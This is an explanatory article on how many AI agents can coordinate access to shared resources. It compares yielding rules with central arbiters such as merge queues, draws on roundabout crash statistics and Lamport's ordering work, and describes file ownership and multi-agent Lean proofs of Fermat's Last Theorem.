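# Local yielding rules and central arbitration for coordinating many AI agents

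## Two ways to decide who goes first

In computing and robotics, an agent is a program, robot or vehicle that chooses its own actions. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language-model agent, which is a program that uses a large language model to pick its next step, such as which file to edit or which email to send. When many agents work in the same place, two or more will eventually want something they cannot all have at once, such as a space, a file, part of a budget or an hour in a calendar. This is a conflict, and the system needs a way to decide who goes first.

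Most systems decide which agent goes first in one of two ways. A yielding rule, like a give-way line on a road, is fixed in advance, and each agent applies it to what it can see locally to work out whether to go or give way. A central arbiter, like a traffic light, is a single component that receives requests and decides which agent goes first. Computer scientists have compared the two methods since the 1970s for programs that share a resource. The choice has become a practical question again now that companies run teams of language-model agents on the same code, accounts and calendars.

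### Four agents and one repository

In software development, for example, a company keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that records every version of every file. A coding agent takes a copy, changes it, and proposes the change as a pull request. If all goes well, the change merges into the main branch, the version everyone else builds on.

Suppose four coding agents work for four developers at an online shop and finish at the same time. Agent 1 has made the product list's sorting ignore capitalization. Agent 2 has made the same list sort in descending order. Agent 3 has written a lookup function that returns a list, and agent 4 has written code that calls this function and expects a dictionary, a different data structure. Each change passes its own tests. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses both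 pairs to illustrate how parallel work goes wrong. Agents 1 and 2 have rewritten the same line, so git, which merges the changes, stops and reports a conflict. Agents 3 and 4 have edited different files, so git combines their work without warning, and the shop breaks when the code runs.

Overlaps like these are common. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, studied 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in 2,807 repositories and found that 40.2% of the repositories had at least two open at once. They replayed the merge for 716 such pairs. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of the pairs where one agent product had written both changes, and in 41.7% of the pairs from two different products. These figures are a lower bound, because a text merge doesn't detect clashes like the one between agents 3 and 4. Conflicts also increase with the number of agents. *Verifying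 Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reports a scripted test in which 2 to 32 agents rewrote one file at once. The number of conflicts was one less than the number of agents, because the first change merged successfully and each of the others conflicted with what was already there. Four agents would therefore produce three conflicts.

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes three options for robots on a collision course. The robots can appeal to a central traffic controller, negotiate with each other, or obey a traffic law they all adopted beforehand, such as keeping to the right. All three options also apply to the shop.

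Under a yielding rule, each agent checks the open pull requests before it merges. GitHub, which hosts the repository, numbers pull requests as they arrive, so the rule might require an agent to wait if an open pull request with a lower number touches any of its files. Once that pull request merges or closes, the agent updates its copy, tests again and checks again. Agent 1 finds nothing ahead of it and merges. Agent 2 waits, reworks the sorting line to fit the new version, and then merges. Each works out its own turn from a list that all four can read. But agents 3 and 4 share no file, so the rule lets both merge and the shop still breaks. A stricter rule, under which every agent waits for every lower number, would reveal the fault when agent 4 reran its tests, provided they call the real lookup function. It would also delay many unrelated changes.

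Negotiation, unlike deciding an order, can find a solution that suits both agents. If agents 1 and 2 exchange messages, they may discover that a single sorting call can both ignore capitals and offer a reverse order, so neither has to redo anything. But the amount of communication grows quickly, because four agents form six pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Shoham and Tennenholtz objected that agents with no law to restrain them might have to negotiate at every step.

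Merge queues already provide central arbitration for merges. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes a queue that takes pull requests first in, first out, and tests each one on a temporary branch containing the main branch and every change ahead of it. Agent 1's change passes. Agent 2's conflicts with it, so the queue removes agent 2's change and rebuilds the branches behind it. Agent 3's change passes, but agent 4's fails when tested on top of it and is removed. The main branch doesn't break, as long as some test exercises the lookup. Agents 2 and 4 must still repair their changes, because the queue only settles the order. A user can also move an urgent change to the front, but this requires a full rebuild of everything in progress.

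Shoham and Tennenholtz worried that pleas would overwhelm an arbiter of this kind. Mediratta and colleagues similarly worry that a planner that must collect requests from thousands or tens of thousands of developers before any agent starts becomes a bottleneck and a single point of failure. A merge queue needs much less input, since it handles only finished work.

In practice the two methods are often combined. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini ran 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude with no agent in charge. Each copy claimed a task by writing a lock file into the repository, and the yielding rule was that a copy had to pick another task if the one it wanted was taken. When two copies claimed the same task at once, git accepted one claim and refused the other, so it served as a very small central arbiter.

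### Harm, progress and fairness

A method can be good at preventing harm, keeping work moving, or sharing turns fairly, but being good at one does not guarantee the others. For example, a rule that no agent may ever merge would prevent breakage but also stop any work from getting done.

*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines all three requirements exactly for programs that share one resource. To prevent harm, a program that holds the resource must release it before another can have it. For fairness, programs must receive the resource in the order in which they requested it. For progress, every request must eventually succeed, provided every program that holds the resource eventually releases it.

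Lamport showed that a central scheduler that serves requests in order of arrival can fail one of the three conditions, fairness. For example, program 1 sends the scheduler a request and then sends a message to program 2. Program 2 reads the message and sends its own request, which reaches the scheduler before program 1's. The scheduler then serves program 2 first, although program 1 asked first. This can happen without any malfunction, and both programs still get a turn.

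Lamport's own solution has no central coordinator. Every program sends each request to all the others, stamped with a logical time (a counter kept higher than the timestamp of any message the program has received), and keeps its own copy of the queue. A program takes the resource when its request is first in its copy and it has received a later-stamped message from every other program. A fixed ranking of the programs breaks ties. This produces the correct order, but if one program stops answering, all of them halt. Every program is therefore a single point of failure, a weakness people usually attribute to the central design.

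Language-model agents have also had trouble making progress. Cursor, which makes a code editor, gave its agents equal status and let them claim tasks through a shared file with a lock. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. The extreme case is deadlock, in which every agent waits for another and none can proceed. A naive rule of giving way to the right causes deadlock when four robots reach a crossing at the same time.

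### Who designs the rule and who applies it

People who call a method centralised or decentralised may be referring to who designed the rule or to who applies it at the moment of conflict, and they don't always say which. The two can differ widely, as they do at a roundabout. Econlib (2013), an economics website, called Britain's roundabouts "a massive form of decentralized decisionmaking", which is a fair description of how drivers use them. Nobody assigns turns, and a driver at the entry looks towards the oncoming traffic and judges whether the gap is big enough, as a chapter from the US National Academies describes.

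Governments and engineers set a roundabout's rules and layout before any driver arrives. According to EZ-pdh's *Roundabouts Part 1*, a course text for engineers, the United Kingdom made it mandatory in 1966 for entering traffic to give way at all circular junctions, which stopped the junctions from locking up. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets the standards for signs, signals and road markings in a national manual, *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023). The manual changes through federal rulemaking, and state manuals must then conform within two years. FHWA's fact sheet *Roundabouts* explains that engineers also curve the approach roads to slow cars down before they reach the circle. Drivers then only have to judge whether a gap in traffic is large enough to enter.

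Other pairings are possible. With a traffic light, a central authority designs the rule and a central device applies it. An actuated signal, which responds to detectors in the road, is closest to a strict arbiter because it receives something like requests. A merge queue has the same structure, with a repository's administrators designing the rule and the queue applying it. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor make up a rule and apply it themselves. Two companies could agree privately to let a third party settle conflicts between their agents, which would be local design with central application.

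So letting agents decide locally is compatible with central design, and may even require it. Agents from different companies can do without a shared arbiter only if somebody has got all of them to adopt compatible rules. Bariach and Law, in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), compare the coming world of agents to waters with "no harbourmaster". Baronchelli, in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), thinks the more likely outcome is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. In either case, the agents would have neither a common designer nor a common arbiter.

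### How far the comparison with roads holds

Roads are a useful case to study because authorities have used both local yielding rules and central arbitration on them for decades and recorded the injuries. For example, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) attributes large reductions in serious crashes to replacing traffic lights with roundabouts. Applying the comparison to AI agents requires matching each road term to its equivalent in an agent system.

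| On the road | Among software agents |
|---|---|
| Junction | Shared resource: a file, a main branch, a budget, a calendar |
| Conflict point, where two permitted paths cross, merge or split | A place where two agents' actions can clash |
| Crash | Damaging clash: broken code, overwritten work, a double payment |
| Speed | Rate of irreversible action |
| Gridlock | Deadlock |
| Give-way line | Yielding rule |
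| Traffic light | Central arbiter, such as a merge queue |

The entry for speed is the least obvious. Lower speed gives a driver more time to react and makes a crash less severe. For a software agent, the equivalent is how fast it does things that nobody can undo. By this measure, an agent that makes a hundred edits a minute to its private copy of the code has a speed of zero, because the edits can all be undone. Sending even one bank transfer would count as movement.

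Software agents also differ from drivers in ways that affect the choice of method. An operator can copy them, so the number sharing a resource can grow from two to a thousand in an afternoon. Copies are also hard to tell apart. If two identical programs meet in identical circumstances and the rule doesn't use a number or name to distinguish them, both will go or both will wait.

Copies may also share the same flaws. Road safety relies on drivers making mistakes more or less independently, so that when one misjudges a gap, the next one brakes. When Carlini's 16 agents began to compile the Linux kernel, every one of them hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. The MIT Media Lab imagines two million agents with the same perfect plan for buying concert tickets at ten o'clock. Xu and colleagues found that in 99.5% of the overlapping pairs of changes on GitHub, the same agent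 product had written both. These pairs conflicted about half as often as mixed ones, so similarity may have some benefit, though the difference may instead arise because repositories that use several products are busier.

Some differences make coordination easier for software agents than for drivers. Agents can send each other their whole plan, while drivers have only a horn and an indicator. Agents can also sometimes undo a step. A repository keeps old versions, so a bad merge may require only an hour's rework. Emails and payments can't be undone this way, so the number of clashes is a poor measure of harm unless we know what the agents were doing.

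Limited visibility probably makes yielding rules harder to use in software than on the road. A driver can see the other car, but a coding agent sees only what its tools show it. Unless someone arranges otherwise, it may not know that another agent exists, so it can't yield to it. A crash is also obvious at once, whereas the clash between agents 3 and 4 could go unnoticed until a customer uses the lookup.

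### The case for each method

The best argument for yielding rules is that they need no central arbiter. Requests don't queue at one component, a single outage doesn't have to stop every agent, and agents whose owners have never heard of each other can share a resource if they follow the same rule. Agents that must check for others before proceeding also have a chance of noticing one that is breaking the rule, which they might miss if an arbiter had already cleared them to go.

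The best argument for a central arbiter is that it sees all the requests together, so it can catch clashes that no agent could detect on its own. It also does not rely on every agent to judge well or report honestly. When something goes wrong, the people responsible have one record to read and one place to change the policy or stop the traffic.

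## What happened to crashes when roundabouts replaced signals and stop signs

The United States had fewer than 50 roundabouts in 1997 and more than 8,800 by 2021, according to *Evaluating the Performance and Safety Effectiveness of Roundabouts* (Savolainen, Gates and colleagues, 2023), a study for Michigan's transport department. At many sites, road authorities replaced a traffic light, which is a central arbiter, with a roundabout, where drivers follow a yielding rule. When researchers compared crashes before and after, injuries had usually fallen, often by more than half. But a conversion also changes the shape of the road and the speed of the traffic, so the fall doesn't by itself show that local yielding is safer than central arbitration.

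### How a modern roundabout works

At a modern roundabout, drivers slow down on the curved approach, wait at the give-way line for a gap in the circulating traffic, and then follow it one way round a central island to their exit. American drivers go round anticlockwise and yield to cars from the left. In Britain, both directions are reversed.

The island blocks the straight line through the junction, so every driver has to steer round it, and drivers go slower on tighter bends. For this reason, the British design standard *TD 16/93* (Standards for Highways, 1993) limits the radius of a driver's path near the entry to 100 metres.

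The yielding rule also slows drivers. Savolainen and colleagues found that drivers in Michigan slowed most in the last 200 feet (about 60 metres) before the give-way line and generally drove faster when they had nobody to yield to. Depending on the site, car drivers accepted an average gap in traffic of 3.3 to 6.9 seconds and rejected an average gap of 1.4 to 3.5 seconds.

### Counting the conflict points

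At a crossroads with one lane in each direction, drivers on each of the four approaches can turn left, go straight or turn right, which makes twelve paths. These paths split, merge or cross at 32 conflict points.

The three paths leaving each approach separate at two points, so the four approaches have 8 diverging points. The three paths arriving at each exit join at two points, which adds 8 merging points.

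The remaining points are crossings, and where traffic drives on the right, none of them involve right turns. The two straight paths on one road cross the two on the other at 4 points. Each left turn crosses two straight paths, one from the opposite approach and one from the driver's left, which adds 8. Each left turn also crosses the left turns from the two neighbouring approaches, which adds 4 more because each of these points is shared by two left turns.

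At a single-lane roundabout, each road has one point where entering cars merge with the circle and one where leaving cars separate from it.

| Type of conflict point | Four-leg crossroads | Single-lane roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging | 8 | 4 |
| Merging | 8 | 4 |
| Crossing | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 8 |

The crossings matter most for injuries because that is where one car hits another in the side at a right angle, or a car turning left meets an oncoming car almost head-on. Merging cars are moving in roughly the same direction, so they tend to collide at a shallow angle.

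A traffic light leaves all 32 conflict points in place but makes cars on many of the conflicting paths take turns. This works as long as drivers obey the light, but one who runs a red can still hit a crossing car at full speed. Failing to yield at a roundabout usually causes a slower, glancing collision.

The number of conflict points is a poor guide to the total number of crashes, however. A roundabout has 75% fewer conflict points, but the same number of cars pass through those that remain. Every car entering from a given road merges at the same place, whichever way it is going.

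### Why a simple before-and-after count misleads

Suppose a junction had 15 crashes in the three years before it became a roundabout and 9 in the three years after. The roundabout may not have caused all of that 40% reduction, because authorities often choose a junction after a few bad years. For example, the Richmond Observer reported that North Carolina's transport department put stop signs on all four corners of a junction in Ellerbe after 15 crashes in five years. Some junctions with high counts are dangerous and some have only been unlucky, and the unlucky ones will probably have fewer crashes next time whatever the authority does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Traffic may also grow or shrink between the two periods, and crashes may be rising or falling everywhere.

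The empirical Bayes method corrects for these problems by estimating how many crashes the junction would have had without the conversion. Researchers first take a group of similar junctions that nobody converted and fit an equation that predicts crashes from traffic volume and other features. They then combine this prediction, P, with the junction's own count, O:

expected crashes = w × P + (1 − w) × O, where w = 1 / (1 + k × P)

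The number k measures how much the underlying crash rates of similar junctions differ. The more they differ, the larger k is, and the more weight the estimate gives to the junction's own record rather than to the prediction. Finally, the researchers adjust the estimate for the length of the later period and the traffic in it.

Suppose that, in the example, similar junctions average 9 crashes in three years and k is 1/6. Then w is 0.4, and the expected number is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 15, or 12.6. If traffic stays the same, the 9 crashes that happened after the conversion are 71% of the expected number. This ratio is called the crash modification factor. The estimated reduction due to the roundabout is therefore 29%, and bad luck in the earlier period explains the rest of the apparent 40%.

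Each factor comes with a standard error, and the true value probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. The method also depends on finding similar junctions, which is hard for large, busy or unusual ones.

### Results from converted junctions

According to FHWA's fact sheet on roundabouts, fatal and injury crashes fall by 78% when a roundabout replaces a signal, and by 82% when it replaces a two-way stop, where only drivers on the smaller road have to stop. Both figures come from the 2010 edition of the *Highway Safety Manual*, an American engineering handbook, and the fact sheet gives no margin of error for either.

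In 2012, Gross and colleagues found a smaller effect on crashes of all severities at 12 signal-controlled junctions in towns and suburbs that became one-lane roundabouts. *Conversion of signalized intersection into single- or multi-lane roundabout* (2012), an entry in the CMF Clearinghouse's online catalogue of such factors, lists their result as 0.74, with a standard error of 0.09. The plausible range is therefore about 0.56 to 0.92, which excludes 1, the value for no change. The two results are compatible because roundabouts prevent injuries more effectively than they prevent minor crashes.

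Jensen's *Safety effects of converting intersections to roundabouts* found the same pattern in 332 Danish conversions, after correcting for general trends and regression to the mean. Crashes fell by 27%, injuries by 60% and deaths by 87%, while crashes that damaged only property fell by 16%. In the United States, *Safety evaluation of roundabouts in Georgia* applied a form of the empirical Bayes method to 27 sites. At four-leg junctions, it found 37 to 48% fewer crashes overall and 51 to 60% fewer with injuries or deaths. The effect can be even larger on fast roads. Bagley's *Evaluation of Roundabouts on High-Speed Roadways* (2020) reports a factor of 0.21 for fatal and injury crashes in North Carolina, a 79% reduction, which is close to FHWA's figure for two-way stops.

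Michigan's results are much less favourable. *Evidence of Mixed Safety Performance among Roundabouts Converted from Signalized Intersections* (Russo, Davis and colleagues, 2014) compared all 22 roundabouts in the state that the researchers knew had replaced signals with 56 junctions that kept their signals. Total crashes nearly doubled, with a factor of 1.92. For fatal and injury crashes the factor was 1.16, and CMF Clearinghouse lists its standard error as 0.32. The true factor could therefore be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8, which includes a large fall, no change and a large rise. The result is hard to reconcile with a 78% fall at these sites, which would require a factor of 0.22.

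The estimate is very uncertain because there were few injury crashes, 35 before the conversions and 60 after. The later period was longer, so the crude rate per junction rose by only 27%, and the empirical Bayes correction reduced this to 16%.

### More lanes, more traffic and people outside cars

The number of lanes explains much of the difference between Michigan and other places. Savolainen and colleagues used the empirical Bayes method on a larger set of the state's roundabouts, with these crash modification factors:

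| Conversion in Michigan | All crashes | Fatal and injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| To one lane | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| To two lanes | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| To three lanes | 3.07 | 1.26 |
| From signals, to one or two lanes | 1.92 | 0.81 |
| From stop signs, to one or two lanes | 1.29 | 0.76 |
| All conversions | 2.10 | 0.92 |

Michigan's one-lane roundabouts had about as many crashes as the junctions they replaced, but 40% fewer crashes with injuries or deaths. That reduction almost disappeared with two lanes, and three-lane roundabouts had more of these crashes than the junctions they replaced, although Michigan has few roundabouts that large. A second lane brings back some of the crossing paths that a roundabout is meant to remove, because a driver who leaves from the inner lane has to cut across the outer one. Drivers entering the roundabout also have to judge gaps in two streams of traffic at once.

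These roundabouts also carry more traffic. Russo and colleagues noted that their sites were generally busier than those in earlier studies, especially on the smaller road, and advised care at busy junctions. Since engineers build extra lanes for heavy traffic, the Michigan data can't fully separate the effect of the lanes from the effect of the traffic. The two Michigan studies also don't independently confirm each other, since they cover the same state and Savolainen and Gates worked on both.

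The estimate also depends on the method. When Savolainen and colleagues compared roundabouts with ordinary junctions, the factor for fatal and injury crashes was 0.73, but it was 0.92 when they followed the same junctions over time. Under both methods, roundabouts had more crashes overall but fewer injuries, so Michigan's roundabouts could be called a failure or a modest success depending on whether one counts only crashes or only injuries. The researchers judged that they were generally a net benefit.

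The results for pedestrians and cyclists are also mixed. At an ordinary four-leg junction, each pedestrian crossing meets three entering and three leaving vehicle paths, which makes 24 conflict points across the four crossings. At a single-lane roundabout, each crossing meets only one of each, which makes 8. British research seems to support this. FHWA's *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Mini-Roundabouts* (2023) describes an earlier study of about 300 small urban roundabouts that had roughly half as many pedestrian crashes as two-way stops or signals. But cyclists had higher crash rates at these roundabouts than at two-way stops.

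Pedestrians at roundabouts also depend on drivers to stop without a red light. At Michigan roundabouts on motorway interchanges, fewer than 45% of drivers stopped for pedestrians. When engineers in Peterborough, England, replaced signals with a small roundabout in the late 1960s, some pedestrians complained that it was harder to cross. Blackmore (1970), in *Capacity of Single-Level Intersections*, found from film that pedestrians were getting across faster on average. He thought they found it harder because they now had to decide for themselves when to go.

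### All-way stops and mini-roundabouts

Replacing a two-way stop with a roundabout gave the larger of FHWA's two reductions, 82%. A change from central to local control can't explain any of that fall, because drivers on the smaller road at a two-way stop already look for a gap and decide for themselves when to go. This is a problem for the idea that local yielding is the main cause of the gain, since two-way stops should then be safe too.

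A two-way stop lets traffic on the main road pass at full speed, while an all-way stop makes every driver halt and then go in order of arrival. The all-way stop keeps the ordinary crossroads layout, with no island and all 32 conflict points. Even so, the Richmond Observer reported that North Carolina's transport department said all-way stops reduce deaths and injuries by 77%. That is close to the effect of a roundabout, though the comparison is rough because the figure comes from a press release that gave no method. It still suggests that a local rule can work well without a special layout if everyone slows down.

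Converting an all-way stop to a roundabout should then bring little further benefit. A 2007 American study listed in CMF Clearinghouse's *Convert all-way, stop-controlled intersection to roundabout* found close to no change in crashes of all kinds, with a factor of 1.03 and an adjusted standard error of 0.18. The evidence on injuries is less clear. CMF Clearinghouse also lists a 2013 result from Qin and colleagues, who reported a factor of 0.544 for fatal and injury crashes, with a standard error of 0.196. If that result holds up, the roundabout's layout prevents some injuries even where the earlier rule already made everyone stop.

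Mini-roundabouts also help separate the effect of the yielding rule from the effect of the layout. Drivers yield as they do at a larger roundabout, but the central island is small and low enough for large vehicles to drive over, and the path through the junction may bend less. Mishra, Pulugurtha and Mathew (2022), in *Safety Effectiveness and the Role of Geometric, Traffic, and Crash History–Related Factors*, studied 25 American mini-roundabouts on roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour. Fatal and injury crashes fell by 61% where only the smaller road had previously had stop signs, but rose by 74% where the mini-roundabout replaced an all-way stop.

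All six of FHWA's estimates for roundabouts that replaced all-way stops pointed to fewer crashes, but only one, a 39% fall in crashes between vehicles, was statistically significant. That result was just past the usual threshold, which is weak evidence when six outcomes are tested. FHWA also reported a 42% fall in fatal and injury crashes at nine former two-way stops in Washington State. That estimate partly repeats older research, because FHWA used the large reductions from earlier studies as a starting assumption. Its analysis of three states without this assumption found no significant change at former two-way stops.

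*Accidents at off-side priority roundabouts with mini or small islands* (Green, 1977) compared injury accidents before and after engineers installed small islands at several kinds of British junction. Where drivers on a smaller road had given way to a main road, all injury accidents fell by 34%, and fatal and serious ones by 46%. At 13 former traffic lights, fatal and serious accidents fell by 62%. The result at the former traffic lights is some of the best evidence for replacing an arbiter with local yielding, because the new islands were small, though 13 sites is not many.

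Another 31 of Green's sites were already roundabouts. There the islands shrank while the yielding rule stayed the same, and injury accidents rose by 91% at every type of site except three-arm junctions with a single kerbed island. The changes may also have brought in more traffic, because British engineers were then shrinking islands to increase capacity, and Blackmore's trials on public roads raised it by 20 to 35% this way. But that much extra traffic would hardly account for nearly twice as many accidents, so the smaller islands probably caused much of the increase. Drivers may also have followed the rule less well than before. On Blackmore's test track, they had trouble keeping to it when the island was very small and nothing steered them to one side as they entered.

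### Britain changes the rule but not the roads

In the 1960s Britain came close to running the opposite experiment when it changed the priority rule on existing roundabouts. Until then, British roundabouts had no fixed priority, a practice described in a parliamentary question as a "first arrival rule" (Hansard, 1964). In busy periods, cars kept entering until those inside could no longer reach their exits, and the roundabout locked up.

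In October 1958 the government's Road Research Laboratory put up signs at a roundabout in Middlesbrough telling drivers to give way to traffic from their right. *Taming the streets*, a history of British roundabouts, says that the laboratory changed nothing else and that much of the congestion soon disappeared. More trials followed, and Blackmore (1963), in *Priority at roundabouts*, reported that the new rule raised capacity by about 10% when roundabouts were overloaded and cut both delays and injury accidents by about 40%.

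Drivers changed their behaviour. In *Measuring precedence at roundabouts*, Holroyd counted which drivers gave way at the entries to Gants Hill in Essex. With the counts adjusted to equal traffic entering and already on the circle, entering drivers did 57% of the yielding before the change and 87% after it.

The government tried the signs at 80 roundabouts and then announced a national rule in November 1966. Hansard (1966) records a general advisory rule, with white lines on the road and some exceptions, though later American accounts often describe it as mandatory.

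The national results for safety were much weaker than those from the first trials. TRL's annual report, *Road Research 1971*, compared the 18 months to June 1966 with the 18 months to June 1968. Fatal and serious accidents at roundabouts under the new rule fell from 1,589 to 1,466, or 7.7%, while those in the country as a whole fell by 6.8%. Relative to the national trend, accidents at these roundabouts fell by only about 1%, which was not statistically significant. With counts this large, a real relative drop of more than about 8% would probably have shown up.

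The national figures could still be consistent with the 40% reduction in the trials. Blackmore counted all injury accidents, while the national figures cover only fatal and serious ones, and TRL noted that the rule might have prevented minor accidents, for which it had no data. The trial sites were also congested, so drivers there may have had the most to gain from a clear rule. Some drivers elsewhere may already have been yielding to the right, which would make the national change look smaller. Even so, if the rule had prevented 40% of serious accidents everywhere, the drop would almost certainly have shown up in the national figures. According to Hansard, a minister later told Parliament that accidents on London roundabouts had dropped by 4.9% since the change, but injury accidents across Britain fell by 8.5% over the laboratory's two periods, so the London figure is not clear evidence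 of a benefit.

Results were better at the 55 roundabouts that were exceptions to the national rule, where road markings gave priority to traffic from one or more entry roads and drivers on the circle had to yield to it. Casualties there were 16% lower than the national trend predicted, and deaths and serious injuries were 32% lower, although the second result was only borderline statistically significant. For safety, it may matter more that everyone knows who must yield than that the entering driver yields. However, these sites were unusual and there were few serious casualties, 60 before and 38 after.

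Keeping traffic moving, however, depends on which cars have to yield. If circulating cars must stop for entering ones, the circle can fill up and lock. Dutch roundabouts long gave priority to traffic from the right, which meant entering traffic, and SWOV, the country's road safety institute, noted in the 1980s that the problems with them had mainly been with capacity.

### How much credit the yielding rule deserves

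Roundabouts seem to have been safer than signals even before Britain adopted a national rule that entering traffic must yield. Blackmore cites a January 1964 study of five junctions where engineers had replaced signals with a roundabout or a roundabout with signals. The risk of injury was appreciably lower with the roundabout, especially for pedestrians. Five junctions are too few to settle the question, and some roundabouts already had trial signs by then, but the result suggests that a circular layout can reduce injuries without a national yield rule.

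These cases suggest that the layout and lower speed produced most of the reduction in injuries. Changing the rule on existing roundabouts had little measurable effect on serious accidents across Britain. Shrinking the islands while keeping the rule was followed by far more accidents. Two-way stops use local yielding and have a poor record, while all-way stops, which make every driver stop, seem to do about as well as roundabouts. The effects of layout and speed are hard to separate because the layout works partly by lowering speed.

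The yielding rule still made the layout usable, because without it busy roundabouts locked up and lost much of their value. Yielding can also handle as much traffic as an arbiter. On the laboratory's test track, the best yielding layout had virtually the same capacity as the best traffic signals.

Local yielding also works with imperfect drivers when the layout makes their mistakes less dangerous. At the Michigan sites that Savolainen and colleagues observed, more than 80% of drivers yielded to traffic in the circle. A similar rate of failure would be disastrous where cars cross at full speed, but one-lane roundabouts in the state had 40% fewer fatal and injury crashes than researchers would have expected without the conversion.

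The crash records therefore support the claim that drivers can do without a central arbiter, and suffer fewer serious injuries, where the layout is simple and traffic is slow. They don't support the claim that yielding is safer than arbitration in general, and the advantage shrinks or disappears when engineers add lanes. A company that replaced its AI agents' central arbiter with a right-of-way rule would be copying only the roundabout's give-way line. It would have no reason to expect a 78% reduction in damage unless it also found equivalents for the island and the bend.

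## Reducing the number of conflicts between agents

A roundabout has 8 conflict points, compared with 32 at a crossroads, so drivers have to give way in fewer places. Designers of agent systems can similarly reduce the number of places where agents could conflict. If two agents never use the same file, they need neither a yielding rule nor an arbiter.

### How quickly clashes multiply

Suppose n agents each pick one of k files at random. The agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the two agents in any pair pick the same file with probability 1/k. The expected number of clashing pairs is therefore:

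n(n − 1) / (2k)

With 10 agents and 90 files, there are 45 pairs of agents, so the expected number of clashes is 45/90, or 0.5. With 100 agents and the same 90 files, there are 4,950 pairs and the expected number is 55, which is 110 times as many clashes for ten times as many agents.

Even the 10 agents have about a 40% chance of at least one clash. Among the 100 agents, about 39 would find that another agent had reached their file first. This is fewer than the 55 clashing pairs because three agents on one file make three pairs but only two latecomers.

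These figures are probably too low for real projects, where much of the work is in a few files. Copies of one model may also make the same choices, as when Carlini's 16 agents all fixed the same bug. If each of the 100 agents had a 50% chance of picking one popular file, and otherwise picked at random from the other 89, the expected number of clashing pairs would be about 1,250.

Larger tasks also cause more conflicts. If every agent edits three random files instead of one, any two agents share 3 × 3/90 files on average, nine times as many as before.

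### Giving each file one owner

Under file ownership, only one agent may edit each file. If 10 agents own 9 files each, the expected number of clashes falls from 0.5 to zero. Anthropic advises people who run teams of its coding agents to divide the work this way. But with 100 agents and 90 files, at least 10 agents would own no file unless some files were split.

Dividing the files between teams helps much less. Suppose the 100 agents form ten teams of 10, each with 9 files of its own. Each team has 45 pairs of agents, so the expected number of clashes is 5 per team, or 50 in total, barely below the original 55. Fewer pairs can clash, but each of those pairs is more likely to, because its agents have fewer files to choose from.

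Ownership also has drawbacks. Someone has to assign it before work starts, and an agent may discover halfway through that it needs to change a file it doesn't own. If it has to ask the owner to make the change, the owner becomes a central arbiter for that file. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes a more flexible arrangement in which coding agents declare what they intend to change and can revise this as they work.

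Dividing a budget can also waste some of it. If four agents get $250 each, one that needs $400 is stuck even if another has $150 to spare. Some things can't be divided, such as the only free hour in a manager's calendar.

### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

In 2026 Anthropic used teams of Claude agents to write two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that let a computer check every step. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995, is about the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Positive whole numbers can solve it when n is 2, as in 3² + 4² = 5², but never when n is a larger whole number.

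Dozens of agents worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines for the proof published in September. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University researchers had designed for this kind of work.

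*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why shared files had been a problem for large Lean projects. When an agent changes a file, Lean recompiles everything that depends on it, even if the agent changed only a proof. Earlier teams therefore had to merge their work through a single queue, which became a bottleneck.

Prove2Me stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, and nobody can edit a statement after publication. This lets an agent use a theorem before anyone has proved it. For example, one agent can prove a large theorem by assuming two smaller ones, while two other agents prove the smaller ones in their own files. Once both succeed, the large theorem is proved too. A shared graph records which statements depend on which, so an agent looking for work can find an unproved statement that is ready to work on.

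In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second proof by 1,000 agents without Prove2Me. A lead agent directed 999 helpers. Each had its own virtual machine and branch of the code. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in a common database, then submitted their proofs to a main branch, where an automatic grader checked them. They finished in 28.7 hours.

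Both projects combined partition with local claiming and central control:

| | Dozens of agents on Prove2Me | 1,000 agents with a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | A separate file for each statement and each proof | A separate machine and branch for each agent |
| Local claiming | Agents chose unproved statements from the graph | Agents claimed tasks in the database |
| Central control | One shared graph, automatic checks on proofs, and occasional priorities from a researcher | A lead that assigned work, one database, and one checked main branch |

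The separate machines prevented conflicts over computing resources as well as files. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

The database combined local and central methods. An agent could claim a task without asking the lead, but every claim went through one component that had to handle simultaneous writes from up to 1,000 agents. Carlini's much smaller team used Git for the same purpose.

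The 1,000-agent team was faster and used a third as many output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates), but this doesn't show that it was better organised. It had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas from the earlier project. Neither project compared teams with and without partition under the same conditions. The closest comparison is with the failed attempts before Prove2Me, but the platform introduced the graph, the separate files and a search tool all at once.

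Prove2Me's other projects suggest that a well-divided task may not need many agents. Chen and colleagues report that six agents wrote 151,000 lines of Lean from one textbook in 13 days. A centrally organised project with 30,000 agents had written 130,000 lines from another textbook in seven days. The books and models differed, so the platform may not be the reason that six agents were enough.

Proofs are also easier to divide than most software, because a theorem's statement specifies exactly what other agents can rely on and Lean checks whether a proof establishes it. But separate files didn't stop one agent's mistake from affecting another's work. In a different Prove2Me project, an agent built part of a proof on a statement that a second agent then disproved. The first agent had to add a missing condition before the work could continue.

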